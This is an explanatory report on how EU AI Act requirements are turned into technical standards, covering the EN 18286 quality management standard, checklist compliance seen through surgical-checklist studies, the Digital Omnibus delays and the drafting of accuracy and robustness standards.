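# How technical AI safety work relates to regulatory standards and compliance

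## What regulators ask of AI systems and what standards are for

Technical AI safety is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and to identify when they won't before anyone is harmed. AI regulation sets legal conditions on selling and using those systems. The two overlap where a law requires a system to be accurate, robust or controllable by humans, because someone must then decide what a company has to measure and what result is good enough. Legislators mostly leave that decision to standards committees, testers and auditors, who draw on technical research where it exists.

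The most developed example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, concern high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, or if it serves as a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops or markets the system, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

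### From the law to the test

The EU AI Act follows the approach of European product law, which regulates toys, lifts and machines in much the same way. It sets essential requirements, which are goals written into law without a method or threshold for meeting them. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives two examples: people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". The Act doesn't specify either requirement further, so each provider has to judge how risky its own product is and what would be adequate.

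Standards are meant to narrow that judgement. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to turn the goal into steps that a company can follow. When the Commission publishes the reference of the finished document in the EU's Official Journal, the document becomes a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that whoever follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The Joint Research Centre points out in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that the presumption depends on this publication. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that satisfies the law in another way has to make the whole case for its compliance itself.

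Before a product goes on sale, it undergoes a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Sometimes an outside body does this, but often the maker does it alone and signs a declaration, as with most of the uses listed in the AI Act. Once the product is on sale, national authorities carry out what lawyers call market surveillance. They can inspect the product, demand the paperwork, and order the company to fix or withdraw it.

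Legislators have decent reasons to set goals without specifying test methods. A statute takes years to amend, and a test method fixed in 2024 could be obsolete before the first inspection. One law also has to cover both a tumour detector and a CV filter, and no single accuracy figure would make sense for both. The people who know how to test such systems also tend to sit on technical committees. Leaving the details to those committees works well enough for voltages, but much less well for deciding how much discrimination to tolerate. Pouget and Zuhdi found the European committees reluctant to set discrimination thresholds because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that the choice belonged to the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission set the numbers itself. For example, it might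 decide that a consistent 20 percent gap in scores between protected groups calls for an investigation of a job-evaluation system, and choose a much lower figure for access to medical care.

Compliance with the Act also depends on standards and national arrangements being in place first. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in standards and in national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The amendments also deferred the dates for high-risk systems, according to an independent guide, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

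### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard sets out what an organisation must do and document, without specifying how well its product must perform. For example, restaurant staff keep a hygiene log of daily fridge temperatures, deliveries and cleaning, and an inspector reads the log but doesn't test the food. A performance standard sets a measurable result that the product must reach in a stated test. To certify a bicycle helmet, a laboratory straps it to a dummy head, drops it onto an anvil at a set speed and measures the shock that reaches the head. If the shock exceeds the limit, the helmet fails, even if the manufacturer's paperwork is in order.

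Regulated industries use both risk management and detailed product specifications. In the risk management that Pouget and Zuhdi describe, a company lists its product's hazards, rates each one for severity and likelihood, plots the ratings on a grid (typically three by three or five by five) and decides which cells it can accept. The existing risk standards, including one written for AI, require the company to set criteria for acceptable risk but give no meaningful guidance on what they should be. By contrast, the Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose HIV or the Covid virus fixes the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics to record, and the thresholds the test must exceed.

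Standards for AI have so far leaned towards process, and the first European standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, describes a quality management system. There is a technical reason for this. Engineers can check each component of conventional software against its specification and then check the combination. A machine-learning model has no components that they can check in isolation, so the evidence has to come from testing the whole model, and good test results are an uncertain guide to how it will behave in new situations. The international standard for safety software, IEC 61508, recommends against using AI in safety-critical functions on roughly these grounds. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, a process standard may be the honest choice, and it does catch some basic failures.

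### What regulators hope to get

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when its inputs or surroundings change, by accident or by attack. A regulator examines a system once, or sees only its test records, but in use the system has to handle dirty camera lenses, unfamiliar accents and people trying to fool it. The regulator hopes that a figure measured before sale will still be roughly true a year later.

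Explainability is the degree to which someone can truthfully tell a person why a system produced its output. Regulators want this partly so that a rejected loan applicant can know whether to contest the decision or what to change. They also want it so that inspectors can find out whether a system relies on something it should not. A plausible but false explanation would not help either of them. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* separates the two needs into local explanations of a single decision and global explanations of the whole model.

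Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop a system. Regulators hope it will guard against failures that nobody thought to test for and provide someone who can answer for the result. This depends on the person noticing errors, which is less likely because of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

### Rules written ahead of the techniques

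When the AI Act passed, there was already doubt about whether research could deliver all this. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with existing research, and argued that many of the rules depended on techniques that did not yet exist. The Act required providers to check their data for bias, but researchers had no agreed definition of fairness to measure bias against. Developers had to notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but no authority had a method for verifying that such a training run was under way. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models had to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, but no such tests existed for a wide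 range of risks. Chinese rules required recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", but the available ways of steering a model's output could not guarantee this.

The survey describes the position in mid-2024. Since then, the number of evaluations has grown considerably, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the main American document the survey covers, an executive order. The paper's examples also mix engineering problems that more research may solve, such as detecting a hidden training run, with questions that no experiment will settle. Choosing a definition of fairness, for example, means deciding whom to protect from what.

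*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* argues that a "requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." It examines two checklists for governments buying AI, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum, and works out which items reviewers could actually check, assuming competent ones are available. Once someone has chosen a metric, reviewers can easily monitor a system in use and flag when the metric leaves its normal range, but they are much less able to say which changes matter. They can measure how often human labellers disagreed about a set of traffic images, but they can't determine what a given level of disagreement implies for a car whose vision system was trained on those images.

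### Checklist compliance

A company facing a requirement that nobody can check still has to show something, so it shows documents. Checklist compliance means meeting the form of a rule (the documents, ticked boxes and signatures) without achieving its intended effect. Scholars described this pattern long before anyone regulated AI.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to the civil rights statutes of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but said little about what employers had to do to avoid it. Personnel managers and lawyers created visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept the presence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked. The regulated organisations thus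 ended up defining what the law meant. Europe's presumption of conformity is somewhat similar, but the deference is deliberate and written into the statute. Industry experts help write a standard, and following it then counts as obeying the law until someone proves otherwise.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors in these settings could seldom examine the work itself, so they examined the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations learned to produce the records that such an audit needs. The result is a ritual that can keep reassuring outsiders whether or not the work improves.

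In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This is the problem of most concern for performance standards. A manufacturer can thicken a helmet exactly where the anvil lands, and a developer can tune a model to a published test. Replacing documents with measurements removes some of the trouble that Edelman and Power described, but it exposes the standard to Goodhart's law.

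### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include technical steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before incision, and social ones, such as having everyone state their name and role. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

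The figures for individual hospitals make this both more convincing and more puzzling. Across all the hospitals, the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. At one of the poorer hospitals that share was zero both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Better use of antibiotics accounts for much of that fall. The share of patients given them properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections dropped from 20.5% to 3.6%. At one hospital in a rich country, 94% of patients received all six steps both before and after the checklist, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The briefings may have caused this, but the researchers had no way of measuring them. Another possible cause is the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to do better when they know they are being studied. The results were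 the same with and without an observer in the room, which is slight evidence against that explanation, but the staff knew about the study either way.

Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the halving found in the first study. After June 2010, the province's hospitals always reported using the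 checklist at least 98% of the time.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the difference arose because the Ontario checklist "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Nobody had filmed the operations, so he was guessing, but later evidence makes his guess a fair one. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the electronic records of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video from the operating room. Staff completed 89% of the items according to the records but 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, which may miss some silent checks, although saying the items aloud is a central purpose of the checklist. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on a similar Belgian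 study, adds that the person who reports compliance is usually a member of the team and may be under pressure to report a good figure.

Differences in support may also help explain the different results. Each hospital in the first study had a local leader, management backing, information about its own weak points and a visit from the researchers. Ontario required no formal team training, though nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Urbach, Dimick and colleagues debated the evidence in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*. Haynes and Gawande, defending the checklist, pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported national programme. They also objected that the Ontario study had measured outcomes too soon. That objection is hard to accept because the Ontario study began counting three months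 after each hospital adopted the checklist, while their own study began in the first week.

Urbach and Dimick thought the original effect was inflated. They argued that large benefits appear mainly where researchers select the hospitals or the patients. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a full safety programme, while the state as a whole showed no effect. Hospitals that finish a demanding programme probably differ from those that drop out. The one randomised trial published by then, in two hospitals, found no statistically significant fall in deaths. Ontario also had less room to improve, since about 61% of its procedures were day cases. Even in the first study, the fall in deaths at the richer hospitals was not significant on its own. Poor use and an inflated first result could easily both be true, and the studies cannot separate them. The ministry's figure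 of 98% does not help, because it would have been the same in either case.

Four questions bring out what was wrong with that figure, and they apply equally well to a rule about AI:

1. Does the rule name something measurable? Ontario's did, namely the share of operations in which staff used the checklist. The deaths and complications that the checklist was supposed to prevent were not part of it.
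2. Who tests? The hospitals tested themselves, typically through one of their own operating-room nurses.
3. What happens on failure? The public could read a low score. The rule relied on embarrassment, and almost no hospital reported a score that would cause any.
4. Does checking continue after approval? Reporting went on for years, but the hospitals were still counting their own ticks.

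## Europe's first AI Act standard: a quality management system

EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, sets out what a quality management system should contain. A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and records that a company uses to control how it designs, tests, sells and repairs its products. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. Manufacturers have used these systems for decades, many of them based on ISO 9001, an international standard that applies to any industry.

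### Five years from committee to Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the committee that wrote the standard, in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committee started work while legislators were still changing the text. The Commission's list of requested standards covers risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

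The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission issued a new request in June 2025 to match the final Act, and the committee missed the new August deadline too. Two extra months were unlikely to be enough, because the drafts had other faults. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had read all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

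A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment on the draft. The committee then revises the draft, and the national standards bodies hold a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two organisations' technical boards shortened this procedure for the AI Act standards in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. They called the measures exceptional and temporary.

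EN 18286 was further along than those six, and its draft was ready for enquiry that month. Sources differ on the dates of the later steps, mostly because they are dating different events. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) puts the approval in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records the adoption on 12 July, and CEN and CENELEC published the text that month. The Parliament's briefing puts the standard's appearance in October, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date the standard became applicable. The October date matters most to a company relying on the standard, because the presumption of conformity began then.

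### What a provider has to do

Article 17 lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must include. These include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing before, during and after development, rules for handling data, a plan for monitoring the product after sale, and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has seven chapters of requirements. The provider must identify the laws that apply to its system and decide how to meet them. Management must adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities and supply competent staff. The longest chapters cover the product from first idea through design, testing and documentation to its use by customers, including how the provider must handle suppliers, later changes to the system, serious incidents and faults. The last chapter requires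 the provider to review whether the quality management system is working and improve it.

According to the draft's introduction, quality "can be understood as compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A car maker's quality system is meant to ensure that its cars run reliably, and customers soon notice if they don't. Under the draft's definition, an AI system has quality if the provider has met its legal duties. Several of those duties are vague, and standards were supposed to make them precise, but this definition refers the provider back to the law.

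The length of each part of the draft also suggests where its drafters could be specific. The clause on verification and validation, where a provider shows that its system works, takes up about a page. The clauses on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents take up about three. A two-page annex on consulting the people whose fundamental rights the system may affect is informative, which in a standard means that it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

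The Commission reviews AI Act standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal, is the kind of document that the checklist was designed to discourage. Its draft has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence". The drafters had little choice, since Article 17 itself regulates the organisation.

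The standard gives a correspondingly narrow presumption of conformity. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and a table in the standard, Annex ZA, determines exactly which provisions it covers. It does not help a provider if an authority doubts that the AI system is accurate enough or that a person can effectively oversee it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that "This standard changes everything", which seems overstated because the presumption covers how the company is run but not how the product performs.

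### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023. It applies to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it follows the standard. European committees prefer to adopt international standards where they fit, and adopting this one would have saved much time. The Commission examined it and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its overall objective and its definition of "risk" differed from the Act's.

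The second difference changes what a company looks for. In ISO's management standards, risk is broadly the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a late product launch or a lawsuit counts as a risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, if a hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers and nobody is likely to notice or sue, it poses little risk to its maker's objectives but a considerable risk to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so a conscientious company would probably catch the problem under either standard, but a less conscientious one could rank it low and still follow its own procedures.

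In practice, the European draft and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap a good deal. BSI (2026), the British standards body, described them to companies at a July webinar as "same family, different object", and the draft has an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

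### A maker of recruitment software

Suppose a sixty-person company plans to sell software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, a high-risk use under the Act. Before designing anything, the company would write down which legal duties apply, who is responsible for each, and how it will show that it has met them. It would also state the software's intended purpose, ranking warehouse applicants, so that nobody could later claim the tests covered other jobs, such as nursing.

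The data records would cover where the old CVs came from, who decided which past applicants counted as good hires, and what was missing. If nine in ten of those hires were men, the company would have to record that and explain what it did about it. The risk file would list ways the software could harm applicants, such as treating a career break as a lack of experience, with a remedy for each. If the software runs on another firm's language model, a written agreement would set out what information and technical access that firm must provide. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirm this duty.

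Testing produces the most paperwork. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the metrics used, the test data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also requires the expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people. After the sale, the company would collect information from employers about how the software performs, report serious incidents, and decide whether a retrained model needs testing again. Most of this is sensible, and a good inspector could check nearly all of it in a few days.

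The inspector would still not know how good the software has to be. Suppose that, in tests, one such company's software finds nine in ten of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would have shortlisted. A second company's software finds six in ten, and only four in ten among applicants over fifty, but the company had set its own pass mark at 55%, so the signed report records a pass. Both companies could run the same procedures and keep equally good files. EN 18286 applies to every sector, so it could hardly contain a pass mark for ranking warehouse workers, and it gives the inspector no grounds for preferring the first company.

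An authority could still act against the second company under other articles, which require an appropriate level of accuracy and an examination of possible bias. Without a numerical threshold like the 20 percent gap that Pouget and Zuhdi proposed as a trigger for investigation, it would have to argue about what "appropriate" means. The management system would help, because without it, perhaps nobody would have measured the results for applicants over fifty. But the authority has to ask for the file first. For recruitment software, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, including the check that its quality management system meets Article 17, and a rejected applicant has no general right to see the technical documentation.

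### The missing standards and the problem of checking

The standards that could fill this gap were still in development in October 2026, according to the Parliament's briefing. CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have the key ones available by the end of the year. Some drafts are now being circulated by national bodies. Slovenian editions of the logging standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and the cybersecurity standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), are both dated 1 July 2026. The drafts on accuracy and robustness and on human oversight, which bear most directly on how well a system works, are also unfinished. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It points their makers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

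The Commission's checklist should make it harder for the remaining standards to specify only procedures. It calls for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. An accuracy standard that told providers to choose a suitable metric and threshold would fail if reviewers applied these criteria strictly. Under a looser reading it would pass, and companies like the second one above would go on setting their own pass marks. Reviewers will be under some pressure to be lenient after waiting years for a standard.

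Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for the time being. It said it might issue guidance to cover the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards turned out to be unsatisfactory. A common specification would at least let the Commission set thresholds itself, as Pouget and Zuhdi suggested.

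The July 2026 amendments try to make the rules workable in a more modest way, mainly by cutting duplication. Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. They may also scale their quality management system to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed for a compliant product. Some systems that already meet the EU's general cybersecurity law count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must also request standards that let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and the law on its type of product at the same time. These changes would save the sixty-person company some work, but it would still have to choose its own pass mark.

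Some computer scientists would like programs to do part of the checking, an idea known as computational compliance. Software would check an AI system against its legal requirements throughout its life, instead of people assembling a file before the sale. A program is well suited to confirming that the logs are complete, that the test report is signed, or that the model on sale is the one the company tested. But it can't determine any better than an inspector whether finding six in ten suitable applicants is appropriate, because it has no figure to compare the result with. Using a language model to write the compliance report itself adds the risk that a company could get a fluent, complete-looking report on a system nobody had examined properly, a cheaper version of the ritual that Michael Power found in auditing.

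### The Digital Omnibus

Because the standards were late, the EU delayed parts of the law. The duties for the listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. By then CEN and CENELEC had published one standard, and the Commission had not yet cited it in the Official Journal. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those duties to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

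The EU finished with very little time to spare. The Council of the European Union (2026) records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The final text bears the date 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. (The Parliament's own briefing says that the two institutions adopted it on 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June.)

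There is a good case for the delay. If the original date had held, each provider would have had to interpret the essential requirements alone. Large companies can pay lawyers to do that. The sixty-person company would have had to guess, then redo the work if its guess didn't match the published standards. Enforcing the rules that early would also have encouraged checklist compliance.

Delaying the rules does not improve them, however. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. On this view, the EU gained time but left the excessive requirements in place. People who want stricter rules also have reason to worry. The new law sets calendar dates, so if the remaining standards are late again, providers will be in the same position in December 2027 unless legislators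 move the dates again.

A more concrete objection is that systems already on sale can escape the high-risk rules. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that, under Article 111, the rules do not cover a system that reaches the market before they start to apply unless its maker later changes it significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software, which could stay outside the Act indefinitely if it is on sale before 2 December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said this creates an incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market, because they carry the most obligations.

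Soares wrote the article in April, before the final vote, but its dates are the ones that became law. The original Act already contained the exemption, so the Omnibus widened an existing gap by sixteen months for the listed uses. How much that matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Recruitment software that its maker rebuilds every year around a new language model would probably come under the rules before long, while a simple scoring formula that nobody changes might never. Software outside the Act is still subject to discrimination and data protection law, but its maker would not owe anyone the file described above, and a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would have less evidence to ask for.

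### Who writes the standards

JTC 21's membership is a political matter because the committee settles details that can affect who gets a job or a loan. Galvagna (2023) warned in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. According to Euronews (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

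The Commission, by contrast, cites a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both claims could be true. The questionnaire covered the working groups, and experts described themselves, so a self-employed consultant might tick "independent" where the campaigners would count a consultancy. Outsiders cannot tell which claims are right, because the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who other participants work for without their consent, unless official minutes already say so. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to declare their clients, which would be a sensible first step.

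Headcounts are a poor guide to influence. The convenor of the working group responsible for the quality management standard comes from Small Business Standards, which receives EU money to represent small firms. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The trade unions' confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also reasonably argues that technical specifications need people who build the technology, and that companies will be their main users. But attending meetings for years is expensive. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standards work, and the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

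The fast track of October 2025 makes this imbalance worse. A consumer group that finds a gap during the enquiry may get it fixed before anyone relies on the standard under the normal procedure, but the shortened one allows the standard to be published with the gap still in it. Once the Commission has published the reference, companies that follow the standard benefit from the presumption of conformity until a new version replaces it. CEN and CENELEC respond that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that work on the next version will start immediately after publication. This offers some reassurance, but only to groups with the resources to keep participating until the next version.

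Most people have to pay to read the standards. The European organisations hold the copyright and sell the texts through their national members, so free previews typically stop after the introduction. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety standards, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that this applies to standards referenced in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, the public has been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026. The Commission refuses to extend the ruling to drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, which would show who argued for which version. It says that these documents have no legal effect and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

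Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked the Commission who was accountable for all this. In its reply in January 2025, the European Commission (2025) denied responsibility both for what the standards organisations write and for how they go about writing it. The campaigners complained to the Ombudsman in July. The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), opened an inquiry with a letter asking how the Commission monitored the work on AI standards, and how its January statement fitted with *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the Court had ruled that the Commission must monitor such work in detail. The Commission then accepted that duty. It pointed to the seven officials who attend the committee as observers, but maintained that it could not interfere in the technical content so long as the standard followed the correct procedure and met the law's requirements.

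The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. The decision credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewing the finished texts meaningfully, and trying to involve more of civil society. It also suggests ways the Commission could press those bodies to be more open, a request that became the headline of the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) two days later. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on these suggestions, and the Commission cannot simply order private organisations to publish their minutes. EN 18286 had by then been in the Official Journal for six weeks, so any new openness would come in time only for the standards still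 in draft.

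## Accuracy and robustness under Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers how well a high-risk system works. The system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it continues to learn after the sale, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later training. The provider must also protect the system against outsiders who try to manipulate it. Deployers must be told what level of accuracy to expect and which metrics the provider used to measure it.

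Article 15 does not give testers a metric, a limit on how far performance may drop, or a list of the disturbances (perturbations) a system must withstand. It does instruct the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that they were missing. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

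Lawyers and engineers use the same words differently. To an engineer, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. In the Commission's request to the standards bodies, it means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and the share of correct predictions is only one way to measure that. Machine-learning papers on robustness are often about deliberate attacks, which the Act puts under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) tried to connect the legal and technical terms in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Without that connection, a company could present good results from laboratory tests against attacks as proof of robustness, even though the Act's robustness clause concerns faults and unexpected situations that arise without an attacker.

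### One draft standard becomes two

CEN and CENELEC first planned a single "trustworthiness framework" to cover five of the Commission's requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, describes this plan. The committee then split the framework in two and put accuracy and robustness together in one draft, prEN 18229-2. The December edition of the trade union confederation ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave 11 February 2026 as the expected start of the public enquiry. The next edition, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), reported that the working group had dealt with the last objections at the end of January and was about to send the text to the Commission, which had decided to check every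 draft before its enquiry opened.

The plan for a shared standard on accuracy and robustness didn't last. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and has no entry for accuracy or robustness. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, work on a separate robustness standard, Part 5, began on 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same date for Part 4, on accuracy. Other records are out of date. One DIN page is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" although its abstract is about transparency, and the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, still names prEN 18229-2 as the coming reference.

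The public records don't include a reason for the split. The Commission's review is a likely cause. According to ETUC, the review had found enough problems with the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 that the drafters had to rewrite it. Commission officials attributed the delays in general to a shortage of technical expertise. The new projects presumably reuse much of the old text, so the August dates don't necessarily mean that the committee started over.

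The committee's drafts are confidential, so very little of their content is public. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the abstract of the accuracy part, which will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who checked the public record in January 2026, expected the shared draft to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. They thought it unlikely to specify how well a system must perform.

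The standards on accuracy and robustness could still be ready before the rules for the listed sensitive uses apply in December 2027. The enquiry on the quality management standard closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, according to ETUC, but the finished text was in the Official Journal by October. At that pace, the enquiries on accuracy and robustness would have to close by about March 2027.

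### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition that most researchers would accept: a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. The paper then shows that a tester could do little with this definition, because it doesn't specify which changes count as small, which outputs matter, or how stable they must be. These details depend on what the system is for, so the same system can be robust in one setting and fragile in another.

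Robustness can be divided into two questions. The first, "robustness of what", is which aspect of performance must hold steady. A video filter for children should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop might accept many false alarms from a system that detects shoplifters, as long as it catches most shoplifters. Testers would track different metrics for these two systems and worry about different drops in performance. The second question, "robustness to what", is which perturbations the system must withstand. These may include unfamiliar data, invalid entries, interference, bad weather and deliberate attack, but no system needs protection against all of them.

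The use case, the data and the type of model then narrow the list. The use case determines what can go wrong in practice, such as a hospital changing the radiation dose of its scans. The data determine the kind of errors to expect, such as blur and noise in images or typos and changes of style in text. The type of model matters because some designs are more sensitive than others. For example, some training techniques that raise ordinary accuracy can make a model easier to attack.

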